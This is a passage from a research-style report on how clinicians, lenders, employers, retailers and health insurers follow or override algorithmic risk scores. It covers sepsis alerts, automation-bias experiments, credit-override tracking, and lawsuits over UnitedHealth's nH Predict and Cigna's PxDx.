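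Even so, between 74% and 87% of flagged patients did not have sepsis, depending on the site, and the 60% sensitivity overstates the share of sepsis cases the model found. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour if no blood count is available, and the study left out patients who already met the criteria for sepsis by the end of that hour. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If we count them as missed, the model found about 42% of cases.

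The study also defined sepsis partly by whether a patient received cultures and antibiotics, so an alert could be counted as correct because it had led a doctor to order both. Sepsis rates did not change after the new model was introduced, which suggests this didn't happen often. Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the model saved lives. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new model, and more than 100 health care organisations were still using the original.

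### TREWS asks the doctor for an answer

Johns Hopkins developed its own tool, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS). When it raises an alert, a doctor or other senior clinician opens a page in the patient's record, sees why the model flagged the patient, and enters whether she thinks the patient has sepsis. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, a study of clinicians' experiences with TREWS, reports that the developers responded to clinicians' feedback by holding back each alert until the patient showed a sign of organ trouble. Doctors lose some warning time, but they can usually see a reason for the alert.

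The software screened 469,419 visits and raised 31,591 alerts. Clinicians answered 53% of the alerts within an hour, 73% within three hours and 89% eventually. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they answered.

The 89% is a response rate. It counts any answer, including "no", so it doesn't measure adherence or deference. The confirmation rate is closer to a measure of adherence, but it is also hard to interpret. Clinicians confirmed alerts for 10,644 patients, and only 5,388 of those patients met the sepsis criteria later applied to their records. The criteria may have missed sepsis in some of the others, and some may have recovered because they were treated early. Clinicians may also have wrongly agreed with some alerts. Among the alerts they answered about patients who did meet the criteria, clinicians did not confirm 29%.

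Workload and familiarity with the tool affected how clinicians responded to alerts more than the patient's condition did. Clinicians who worked in the emergency department or had recently used the tool were more likely to answer an alert within three hours. Clinicians answered more slowly after a day with many alerts, and in the evening and at night they were more likely to dismiss alerts about patients who had sepsis.

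The evidence that TREWS saved lives comes from 6,877 patients whom it flagged before anyone had ordered antibiotics, a cohort described in the review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*. Roy Adams and colleagues reported in 2022 that, after adjustment, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alert a clinician had confirmed within three hours than among the rest. The study compared flagged patients whose doctors responded differently, rather than patients with and without the tool. Doctors confirm obvious cases faster and tend to dismiss alerts about patients with unusual symptoms or other serious illness, who might have done worse regardless of the response. The researchers adjusted for recorded differences between patients, but doctors may also respond to differences that aren't recorded.

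### Nurses who stand between the score and the ward

Kaiser Permanente, a large health insurer and hospital operator, hides patients' risk scores from ward staff. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes its Advance Alert Monitor, which recalculates the risk of deterioration every hour in its 21 hospitals in Northern California. The alert threshold is an 8% risk of deterioration within 12 hours, so a patient who has only just crossed it probably won't deteriorate in that time.

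The alert goes to a specially trained nurse who works remotely. She reviews the record and, if the alert seems justified, phones a rapid-response nurse at the hospital. The rapid-response nurse gives the patient a standard examination and calls the patient's doctor, who can start treatment, arrange a move to intensive care or ask for palliative care. Afterwards the remote nurse monitors the record to make sure staff follow the procedure.

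The model raises about one new alert a day for every 35 patients. A ward nurse with five patients would see roughly one a week, most of them needing no urgent action, and might never learn how to handle them. A remote nurse covering 700 patients would see 20 a day. Kaiser Permanente's *Real-time alerts associated with lower mortality* (2020) gives avoiding needless interruptions as a main reason for sending the alerts to remote nurses.

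Kaiser introduced the programme at 19 hospitals in stages between August 2016 and February 2019, after trying an earlier form at two others. Escobar and colleagues compared 15,487 admissions in which a patient crossed the alert threshold after the programme had started with 28,462 in which a patient crossed it when the programme wasn't running. Within 30 days of crossing the threshold, 15.8% of the first group and 20.4% of the second had died. After adjustment, the risk of death was 16% lower with the programme (95% confidence interval 10% to 22%). Escobar and colleagues estimate that the programme prevented about 520 deaths a year, with a wide margin of error (209 to 831).

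Duke's Sepsis Watch also puts nurses between the score and the doctor, although they work at the hospital. Every hour, the model estimates whether a patient in the emergency department will develop sepsis within four hours. Rapid-response nurses watch the results in a web application and phone the doctor about patients who seem to need treatment. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) describes how Duke built and introduced the system. There were few enough patients for a nurse to discuss each one properly. On an average day in the six-month pilot, 14 patients met the criteria for sepsis and another seven were at high risk, according to *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*, a later review.

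Phoning a doctor about a risk score takes skill. Elish, one of Sendak's co-authors, also studied the programme with Elizabeth Anne Watkins. They describe nurses who checked the patient's record first and chose carefully when to call, because a doctor might not welcome a nurse's call about a computer-generated score. The nurses turned the score into a clinical argument that a colleague could accept or reject.

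According to the review, 62% of patients received antibiotics within three hours before Sepsis Watch launched, and 90% had blood cultures. The review gives these figures alongside a claim that Sepsis Watch improved care, but they can't show an improvement because they predate the launch.

| System | Who sees the alert first | What that person does | Evidence on deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic, second version | Ward or emergency staff | Varies by hospital | None in the 2026 validation |
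| TREWS | The treating clinician | Enters whether the patient has sepsis | Fewer among patients with a quick confirmation |
| Advance Alert Monitor | A remote nurse | Reviews the record and calls the hospital | 16% lower risk after the programme started |
| Sepsis Watch | A rapid-response nurse | Phones the emergency doctor | None from the pilot |

### Was it the score or the staff?

Along with the risk score, Kaiser hospitals running the programme gained rapid-response nurses who were on duty day and night and had no patients of their own. Staff also received training and followed new procedures for rescue and palliative care. Perhaps more nurses with time to look at sick patients would have saved as many lives without the algorithm.

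To separate the effect of the score from that of the nurses, researchers would need hospitals with both, hospitals with only one, and hospitals with neither. Kaiser's study compares only hospitals that had both with hospitals that had neither. Escobar and colleagues acknowledge that they can't identify the cause or rule out a broad change in hospital culture. They found no clinically significant differences in what staff did, such as how often they measured vital signs or which treatments they gave.

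One result suggests that the alerts helped direct the nurses' attention. Among the 504,889 admissions in which the patient never crossed the threshold, the risk of death hardly changed (3% lower, confidence interval from 7% lower to 2% higher). If better staffing had improved care for everyone, we might expect a clearer benefit in this group. But a hospital that got better at rescuing very sick patients in general would show the same pattern, because those are the patients who cross the threshold.

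A smaller randomised trial by Marin Kollef and colleagues in 2014 gives better evidence about the score alone. In one hospital, a rapid-response team received alerts about some patients but not others. Patients whose alerts the team saw went home sooner, but they were no less likely to die or need intensive care. Together with the nurse-manager trial, this result is a reason to doubt that the score caused most of the improvement at Kaiser, although a trial of this size could have missed a 16% fall in deaths.

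Extra staff are not always necessary. In a randomised trial by Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues at MetroHealth, a sepsis flag appeared in the record and the software also notified an emergency department pharmacist, who could help get antibiotics to the patient. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* reports that, among 598 patients with sepsis, the median time to antibiotics fell from 3.0 hours to 2.3, and the median number of days alive and out of hospital over the next 28 rose from 22.5 to 24.1. MetroHealth used Epic's original model until October 2023, so these gains came from a score that had done badly in Michigan. The trial did not test the flag without the pharmacist, so we don't know how much the flag contributed.

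The same review describes a cluster-randomised trial in Thailand in which an alert raised the share of sepsis patients who received antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%. The median wait fell only from 50 minutes to 46, because the hospital was already treating people quickly and the alert had little delay to remove.

*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared outcomes at two San Diego emergency departments before and after they introduced an alert for nurses. Deaths from sepsis fell by 1.9 percentage points, according to *Role of Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care Medicine*, a literature review. But the San Diego study began in January 2021, at a peak of the covid pandemic, and deaths may have fallen partly for other reasons.

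The most encouraging recent evidence comes from CONCERN, a score based on patterns in how nurses document their care. The theory is that a nurse who is worried about a patient checks on her more often and writes more notes, which the trial protocol describes as signs of increased surveillance. The trial's results, published in 2025 and summarised in NEJM Journal Watch, cover about 60,000 admissions to 74 hospital units. In units with the score, 0.55% of patients died in hospital, compared with 0.95% in the others, or one fewer death for every 250 patients.

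Epic's first model was criticised for detecting clinicians' suspicions, yet CONCERN seems to help by doing much the same. The difference may be who receives the information. A doctor who has ordered antibiotics learns nothing from an alert triggered by her order, but she may not know that a nurse is worried, and CONCERN may work by telling her. The fall in deaths is still surprisingly large, at about 42% before any adjustment, compared with 16% in Kaiser's much more elaborate programme. It would be unwise to expect as much elsewhere until another trial replicates it.

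CONCERN's result goes against the two older trials in which alerts did not reduce deaths. An earlier meta-analysis, *Effectiveness of automated alerting system compared to usual care*, also estimated a benefit, with automated sepsis alerts reducing deaths by 29%. But only six of its 36 studies were randomised, and it used the results of the other 30 as its starting assumption. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a review of sepsis alerts in emergency care, found that only three of 11 studies had measured outcomes.

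*Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned trial in which several Korean hospitals will start using a cardiac-arrest score at different times, in random order. The random order will make the comparison fairer than Kaiser's, where practical considerations mostly determined the order. Some of the researchers work for VUNO, a Korean medical-AI company.

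### Prompts for a difficult conversation

A prediction that a patient is likely to die within months calls for a conversation rather than a drug within the hour, because the patient may want to talk about what matters to her while she still can. Doctors call this a serious-illness conversation, and most people with cancer die without a record of one.

Manz, Parikh and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians*, tested whether predictions could prompt more serious illness conversations at the University of Pennsylvania's cancer clinics. An algorithm estimated each patient's risk of dying within six months. Each week, clinicians received a list of their high-risk patients with upcoming appointments and an email comparing how many conversations they and their colleagues had held. Unless they opted out, they also got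 a text message about the patient on the day of the appointment. The study was a stepped-wedge trial with 78 clinicians, in which groups of clinics began at different times in a random order.

Documented conversations with high-risk patients rose from 3.6% to 15.2% when clinicians received the patients' names, a reminder on the day and a comparison with colleagues. Clinicians still recorded no conversation about 85% of the time. Some may have disagreed with the prediction, and others may have had no time that day or thought the patient wasn't ready.

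The effect lasted and extended to at least one treatment decision. Manz, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations*, followed the clinics for longer and found that 13.5% of high-risk cases led to a conversation, compared with 3.4% before the nudges. Among patients who died, the share who received chemotherapy or similar drugs near the end of life fell from 10.4% to 7.5%. Hospice use, intensive care and deaths in hospital did not change detectably.

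As at Kaiser, the prediction came with other measures that could have changed behaviour on their own. Doctors often know which of their patients are dying, so an email ranking doctors against their colleagues might have worked nearly as well with a list they had drawn up themselves. *Behavioral economic implementation strategies to improve serious illness communication* describes a later trial designed to compare prompts to clinicians with prompts to patients, alone and together, among 166 clinicians and about 5,500 patients. The trial won't show whether the prediction itself matters, because the algorithm selects the patients in every group.

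A false alarm does less harm here than with sepsis. If the patient lives for years, she has had an early and perhaps upsetting conversation, but nobody has given her a drug she didn't need. So a low threshold is easier to defend, and a clinician who follows the prompt without much thought takes a smaller risk.

### When clinicians follow a wrong suggestion

A shortage of time can lead clinicians to ignore an algorithm or to follow it, depending on whether following it adds work or saves it. Responding to an alert on the ward takes extra work, so a busy clinician who does nothing has ignored it. A radiologist reading a scan has to record a finding anyway, and accepting the algorithm's suggestion is often the quickest way to finish.

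Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggestion that was supposedly from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The table gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly.

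| Readers | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced readers got more than half of the images wrong when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The experiment compared wrong suggestions with right ones rather than with no suggestion, so part of the gap in accuracy might remain without the AI. But the gap is too large for that to be the whole explanation, since the readers did well on the other images. The most experienced group had only five radiologists, and the AI was wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate, although such frequent errors should have been easier to notice.

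Many hospitals hope that explanations will help doctors to catch such errors. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. In the study, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read descriptions of patients who were struggling to breathe, along with their chest X-rays and test results, and judged how likely it was that each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Sometimes they saw predictions from a reasonably accurate model, and sometimes from a deliberately biased one, such as a model that diagnosed pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. About half also saw an explanation, which was an image highlighting the parts of the X-ray behind the prediction.

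Without AI, participants were right 73.0% of the time. The better model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with explanations. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with explanations, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The highlighted areas often had nothing to do with the diagnosis, but this did not deter participants. Two-thirds had not known that an AI model could be biased in this way.

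When predictions were shown without explanations, each biased one lowered accuracy by about four times as much as a good one raised it. If these estimates are right, a model would do more harm than good once about a fifth of its predictions were biased like this. However, the participants were answering an online survey about hypothetical decisions and couldn't examine the patient or order another test. A doctor on a ward would have more chances to discover the mistake.

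These two experiments suggest that clinicians trust algorithms too much, but *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that an AI's predictions improved radiologists' estimates when the AI was confident and made them worse when it was uncertain. Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues asked professional radiologists to estimate the probability of various conditions from chest X-rays, and varied whether they saw the AI's prediction and the patient's clinical history. The history improved their estimates, but the AI's prediction did not improve them on average, even though it contained useful information.

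The researchers compared the radiologists with an ideal reader who correctly combines the AI's information with the radiologist's own. The radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own. They also treated it as independent evidence, even though their readings and the AI's were often based on the same features of the same image.

A radiologist who gives an AI's result too little weight can still move too far towards it if she overlooks how much its evidence overlaps with her own. Suppose, as an invented example, that 10% of patients have a certain condition, which is odds of 1 to 9. The radiologist sees a shadow that multiplies the odds by 6, giving 6 to 9, or 40%. The AI also flags the image, and its result alone would multiply the original odds by 6. Because both findings are based largely on the same shadow, together they justify multiplying the original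 odds by only 9, which gives 50%. A radiologist who overlooks the overlap but discounts the AI's result might multiply her own odds by 2.4 instead of 6, and arrive at 62%.

Suppose the AI rates the image as normal with as much confidence as she has that it is suspicious. The two assessments should cancel out, leaving the original 10%. With the same discount, she ends up at about 22%, so she has moved too little. A hospital that looked only at cases like the first would conclude that she showed automation bias, and one that looked only at cases like the second would conclude that she showed algorithm aversion, although she used the same rule in both.

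Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these errors, a hospital should usually give each case to either a person or the AI, and seldom to both. This conclusion assumes that the AI is good enough to work alone, that the law allows it to, and that radiologists would behave in practice as they did in the experiment, where their estimates had no effect on patients. In practice, a radiologist who might have to defend disagreeing with the AI has another reason to move towards its estimate, as the experiments on liability suggested.

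Researchers disagree about whether experience protects clinicians from wrong suggestions. Dratsch's most experienced readers were better at resisting them. But Feiyang Yu and colleagues (2024), who analysed 140 radiologists from the chest X-ray experiment, found that years of practice, specialism and previous use of AI did not reliably predict who benefited from AI help. Yu's sample was much larger, but the tasks differed, and Dratsch tested resistance to planted errors while Yu measured overall accuracy. It would be risky for a hospital to rely on seniority as its safeguard.

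Researchers cannot ethically plant wrong suggestions in the care of real patients, so recent evidence from practice is less direct. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres began using AI to spot growths. In these examinations, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres adopted AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The doctors may have come to depend on the software to show them where to look, which would fit older research on automation bias in pilots. However, the study was observational, and the patients examined without AI after its introduction may have differed from the earlier ones. If the decline is real, it affects the argument for keeping a person in the loop, because a doctor who has lost some skill at finding growths is also less able to notice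 when the software misses one.

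## How do lenders, employers and insurers control departures from a score?

A firm can usually control overrides more tightly than a court can. It can automate the easy cases, require a manager's approval for overrides, or give staff a target for how closely they follow the score. A lender can also find out within months whether the loans its staff approved against a score made money. Some firms have given staff more freedom to override scores, hoping to use what staff know about a customer. Two American health insurers face lawsuits alleging that their staff had little chance to disagree with an algorithm or hardly looked at the cases.

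### Which applicants does a person see?

Some lenders set two cut-off scores. Software approves applicants who score as safer than both, declines those who score as riskier than both, and sends those in between to an underwriter, who decides whether to lend.

Suppose a lender earns $100 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses $400 on a default, so it breaks even on applicants with a 20% risk of default. An underwriter's review costs $5 and moves the estimated risk up or down by five percentage points, with equal probability. If the score puts an applicant's risk at 10%, the lender will approve her whatever the underwriter finds, so the review wastes $5. If the score puts her risk at 20%, the lender expects to make nothing without a review. With a review, it either lends at a risk of 15% and makes $25 on average, or declines her at 25%. The review is therefore worth $12.50 on average,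 more than its $5 cost.

On these figures, a review pays for itself only between 17% and 23%. If it cost $10, that range would shrink to 19–21%. The calculation assumes that the underwriter's adjustments are based on real information. If they are guesses, the lender pays for the review and also turns away some good customers.

### Counting what overrides earn

*Model risk management has to cover the human in the loop* (2026), a blog post by the software vendor NETSOL Technologies, describes an underwriter who approves an applicant in the middle score band because she has noticed something the score didn't reflect. Nine months later the account is in collections, and someone asks why she approved it. Even a good override carries some risk, so the lender can't tell from one default whether her decision was sound and needs to look at many overrides together.

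FICO, which sells credit scores, recommends in *Model Management Best Practices* that lenders record a specific reason for each override and avoid codes such as "miscellaneous". If an underwriter overrides often, FICO advises the lender to find out whether she misunderstands the score or has noticed that the model is getting worse.

Lenders call an override "low-side" if it approves someone below the cut-off and "high-side" if it declines someone above it. A lender can track low-side loans to see who repays, and should compare their default rate with the break-even rate rather than with its average default rate. In the example above, if 15% of an underwriter's low-side loans default, the loans still make an average of $25 each, even if that default rate is three times the lender's average.

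When a lender declines an applicant whose score passes the cutoff (a high-side override), nobody learns whether the applicant would have repaid, just as nobody learns what a detained defendant would have done if released. FICO suggests approving a small portion of these applicants to find out. A lender can accept any losses in exchange for the information, but a court could hardly release people it considers dangerous as an experiment.

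### What happened when lenders got a slider

Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, tested whether giving lenders more freedom improves their decisions. The lenders were suppliers that let business customers pay later. They subscribed to Credit2B, a company whose neural network estimates whether a customer will pay on time, scores the customer from 0 to 100, and recommends a credit limit. Some suppliers required staff to follow the recommended limit. Others allowed small departures, or larger ones with a senior manager's approval.

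At the end of November 2018, about half of 428 lenders, chosen at random, got an on-screen slider that let them raise or lower the model's credit limit. Most lenders used the Credit2B report to document loan approvals. Moving the slider changed the limit on the report, so lenders could depart from the model and still have paperwork that matched their decision. The slider added no information about customers, but it made it easier for lenders to act on their own judgement and encouraged them to do so.

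Before the experiment, the amount lent differed from the recommended limit by about 51% on average in both groups, so even the comparison group was not following the model closely. The gap then widened by about 18 percentage points more among lenders with the slider than in the comparison group. Lenders with the slider made many small cuts and fewer, larger increases, moving money towards customers with lower scores without lending more in total.

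Over the next two months, late payment fell 13% more among lenders with the slider than among those without it. The improvement came mainly from privately held customers with no social media accounts. The slider made no detectable difference to payment by listed companies or by private ones with social media accounts. The model probably had little information about private customers without accounts, while staff could learn about them through orders and conversations. One customer assured a supplier that it would eventually pay because the supplier had been "cool enough" to allow 45 days from the start.

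Lenders with the slider did worse with customers who had many competing suppliers, but their total orders grew 68% more than those of the other lenders. Costello and colleagues suggest that staff knowingly accepted more risk to win sales, which the model didn't account for because it was built only to predict late payment. If so, some overrides that look like mistakes in the payment records were good for the firm. The researchers had order figures only for each lender as a whole, so they couldn't check whether the extra orders came from customers with many competing suppliers.

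Two months is a short time to judge credit decisions. The researchers also chose which groups of customers to compare without registering a plan in advance, although an automated search for differences picked out similar groups. Costello sat on Credit2B's advisory board. The main test measured improvement since December, and customers with low scores have more room to improve, so lenders who moved money towards them might have seen better results even if they had picked them at random. The worse results with contested customers count against this explanation, because lenders also departed further from the model with those customers.

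### When does a loan officer add anything?

A randomised experiment on car loans, *Rise of the Machines*, found that an algorithm made 10.2% more profit than human underwriters, with a 6.8% lower default rate. The underwriters did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans, but their results got much worse on riskier and more complex ones, while the algorithm's stayed fairly stable. Lenders who send only the hard cases to a person may therefore be using people where they do worst relative to the algorithm.

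The car-loan experiment, though, compared people with an algorithm, whereas every lender in the slider experiment had the model's recommendation. A person may do worse than an algorithm and still improve on its recommendation when she has information it lacks. The car-loan underwriters also did especially badly near thresholds where their own interests were likely to conflict with the lender's.

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) is a study of a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. Loan officers added more to profits when decisions drew on "soft" information, which is hard to record as a number, and less when the officers had conflicts of interest. According to a presentation of the study, *The value of Man in AI and Man*, the company relied on people alone until 2020 and on AI alone from 2021. In mid-2023 it brought loan officers back to make the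 final decision after seeing the AI's recommendation.

Pay can create such conflicts. Costello and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Agarwal and Ben-David, which found that loan officers with incentives to bring in new loans disregarded soft information and relied more on hard data. Their loans later performed worse. A lender could therefore see adherence rise after a change in bonuses only because staff had stopped looking for reasons to disagree.

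Telling staff to look for reasons to depart from a score may improve their decisions. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) reports a field experiment, described by Tian Lu of Arizona State University, in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when they were encouraged to question the AI's advice.

### What do bank regulators ask for?

American regulators replaced their main guidance on banks' models on 17 April 2026. The new text, announced in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), supersedes a 2011 letter and is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, also withdrew 1997 examination guidance on credit-scoring models.

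The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* discusses "overlays" and other adjustments that a bank makes to a model's output, but not an employee's override in a single case. It also recommends "effective challenge", meaning criticism of a model by independent experts with enough standing to get it changed. A bank could follow the guidance without checking whether its underwriters' overrides lose money. The guidance is not enforceable, although regulators can act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. It does not cover generative or agentic AI.

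EU rules are more specific for banks that use their own ratings of borrowers to calculate how much capital they must hold. These banks have a reason to rate borrowers generously, because a better rating usually lowers the capital requirement. Article 172(3) of the Capital Requirements Regulation, as quoted in a 2019 query to the European Banking Authority, requires a bank to document when staff may override a rating, who approved each override, and how the loans later performed. The bank must also analyse the results separately for each person who makes overrides.

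EU guidelines published in 2017, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Human judgement in the application of risk parameters* (2017), cover overrides of a model's inputs as well as its outputs. A bank that followed them would have to treat changing an input as an override, whereas Spanish police officers who changed an answer to get a different risk level would leave no override in VioGén's final record. Some judgement can still affect a bank's ratings without counting as an override, because some models require qualitative answers, such as how well a company is run, and giving those answers is ordinary use of the model. Banks should therefore set clear criteria for such answers and record their reasoning so that an outsider could reproduce the rating, according to Open Risk Manual's *Human Judgement*, a wiki page that summarises the guidelines.

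Tracking overrides by person works only if each person makes enough of them. Suppose an underwriter's overrides have a true default rate of 15%. Twenty such loans would produce three defaults on average, but there is about a 7% chance of six or more. A bank with 100 equally good underwriters would therefore find about seven whose overrides looked at least twice as risky as they were. If it disciplined them, the others might well follow the model even when they had good reason to override it.

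### Managers who hire against the test

Employers face a similar choice when they give managers the results of a job test. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that introduced tests for low-skilled service jobs. The tests estimated how suitable each applicant was, but managers could still choose whom to hire. People hired with testing stayed about 15% longer than those hired without it.

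The researchers then compared managers who faced similar applicants but seemed to overrule the test at different rates. Managers who seemed to overrule it more often hired people who left sooner. If managers mostly overruled the test because they had noticed something useful, those hires should have stayed at least as long as the others. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that managers often overrule the test because they are biased or mistaken. NBER's summary of the study, *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring*, reports that relying on the scores identifies long-staying workers better than leaving the choice to managers.

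One objection is that a manager may care about more than how long someone stays. She might prefer a fast worker who leaves after four months to a slow one who stays for six. The researchers could examine output per hour for some of the firms, and they found no sign that managers were accepting shorter tenure to get more productive workers. This only partly answers the objection, because output per hour doesn't capture everything a manager might value, such as how someone treats customers or helps colleagues.

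Tenure still matters a good deal in these jobs because replacing staff is expensive and new workers spend much of their time at the firm in paid training. But the study doesn't show that every override was a mistake. An applicant with a better result may have turned the job down, so the manager only appeared to overrule the test. A few managers could also be good at spotting exceptions even if most are not, as with the bail judges Angelova and colleagues studied. A firm that removed everyone's discretion would lose any benefit from those few managers' judgment.

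### Clearance prices and car parts

Retailers can measure the effect of overrides more easily, because they soon see what customers buy. Their tools forecast demand and recommend prices or stock levels, rather than estimate a person's risk.

Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, studied how managers at the fashion chain Zara used software that recommended markdowns for clearance sales. Managers often departed from the recommendations, partly because they distrusted the tool and preferred to keep things as they were. The study covered seven sales campaigns, according to a summary by IESE, a Spanish business school. During this time, Zara began showing managers easy-to-interpret feedback on their revenue, and adherence rose among those who had ignored the tool most.

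The UCLA Anderson Review notes that the improvement came from small changes to what managers saw on the screen, without any structural change to the calculation behind the recommended prices. So low adherence doesn't necessarily mean a firm needs a better model. But higher adherence makes money only if the recommended prices are better than those managers would have chosen.

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) varied whether merchants at a car-parts retailer could override a data-driven tool. Overall, the overrides reduced profitability by almost 6%. They increased it for products whose sales were still growing and reduced it for mature and declining products. A growing product has a short sales history, so the tool has less data to learn from, and a merchant may know about demand that hasn't yet shown up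 in the data.

This resembles the slider experiment, in which staff improved on the model mainly for customers about whom it had little information. A firm could apply the same principle to risk scores by giving staff more freedom when a case is unlike those in the model's data. The principle doesn't apply to every case near a cut-off, because an applicant near the threshold may be entirely ordinary, and the underwriter is then unlikely to have information that the model lacks.

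Other lessons from retail apply less well to courts and insurers. A merchant who orders too many brake pads will soon see the unsold stock, but a judge or an insurer may never learn what would have happened after the opposite decision. A retailer can reasonably judge an override by profit alone, but that would be a poor standard for an insurer, which may save money by refusing care that a patient needs.

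### A 1% target at UnitedHealth

UnitedHealth, America's largest health insurer, has used an algorithm called nH Predict to estimate how many days of care patients will need after leaving hospital, for example in a rehabilitation centre. STAT, a health news site, reported from internal documents that managers set clinical staff a target of keeping patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length the algorithm projected, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*. UnitedHealth has said that it uses the tool only as "a guide".

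The effect of such a target would depend on whether it applied to each patient or to an average. For a patient with a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is about five hours, which leaves almost no room for judgement. If the target applied to an employee's average over 50 such patients, she could exceed the projections by ten days in total. One patient who needed two more weeks would then put her over the limit unless she shortened somebody else's stay.

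A target of this kind penalises staff even when an override is justified. That gives them a stronger reason to defer than the penalty in McLaughlin and Spiess's model, which applies only if a judge departs from the recommendation and turns out to be wrong. The target could also make the algorithm look more accurate than it is. If staff stop paying for care on the projected day and patients then go home, the recorded stays will match the projections whether or not the patients had recovered.

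Former patients and the families of patients who died have sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota. They allege that the company used nH Predict to override doctors' decisions and wrongly refuse care to members of Medicare Advantage, the private version of the public insurance scheme for older Americans. In February 2025 the court dismissed several claims but let the plaintiffs continue to argue that UnitedHealth breached its contract with members and its duty of good faith, as Becker's reported in *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward*. The court has not found that the 1% target existed or that the algorithm caused anyone to lose care.

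The case may eventually produce better evidence. *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* (Becker's) reports that on 9 March 2026 a magistrate judge granted, at least in part, six of the plaintiffs' seven categories of document requests. HMP Global's *It’s Getting Hot in Here for Payers* (2026) reports that these cover how the algorithm works and whether the company designed it to replace doctors' judgement. The most useful records for judging human review would show how often staff departed from the projection and what happened to those who did.

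In May 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) reset the deadlines for gathering evidence and deciding whether the plaintiffs can sue on behalf of a larger group. UnitedHealth has since asked to add a defence based on the rule that courts should not effectively change prices a regulator has approved. The plaintiffs opposed this request on 17 August in *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion for Leave to* (2026), arguing that the deadline had passed more than a year earlier.

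According to the insurance broker NFP, a US Senate committee report found that growing use of AI-based claims software had contributed to a surge in the largest insurers' refusals to cover care after a hospital stay. We can't tell from this increase whether staff deferred to the software or agreed with it.

### Cigna's doctors and PxDx

The allegations against Cigna, another large health insurer, concern the volume of claims rather than a target. Its PxDx software compares the procedure on a claim with the patient's diagnosis and flags claims to refuse. PxDx doesn't produce a risk score, but here too a person must approve an algorithm's output. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), the plaintiffs allege that Cigna's doctors used PxDx to refuse thousands of claims at once, without meaningful medical review. Their original complaint alleged that doctors refused more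 than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

At that speed, a doctor could not have read a patient's file, so her approval would add nothing to the software's decision. Each refusal would still carry a doctor's name, and the adherence rate would be close to 100%.

Cigna disputes that PxDx was responsible for some of the refusals. It submitted a sworn statement from one of its doctors, Julie Kessel, and the judge accepted that three plaintiffs had no standing to claim PxDx had denied their treatment, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*.

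At the end of March 2025, the judge ruled on Cigna's request to dismiss the case. According to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025), he found that none of the six plaintiffs had given enough facts to support a claim for denied benefits, but he allowed them to try again. He let at least some of them proceed with claims that Cigna had breached its duties to members and competed unfairly, because Cigna's own terms required a human doctor to evaluate whether care was necessary, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). At this stage a court decides only whether the allegations, if true, would support a legal claim.

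Two named plaintiffs remain after a third left the case through a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) dated 12 August. In another *Joint Stipulation* (2026), dated 24 August, both sides asked for more time to gather evidence and to argue whether the case can cover other members. As of that filing, no court had decided how closely Cigna's doctors looked at the claims they refused.

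## What happens when a team discusses the score before deciding?

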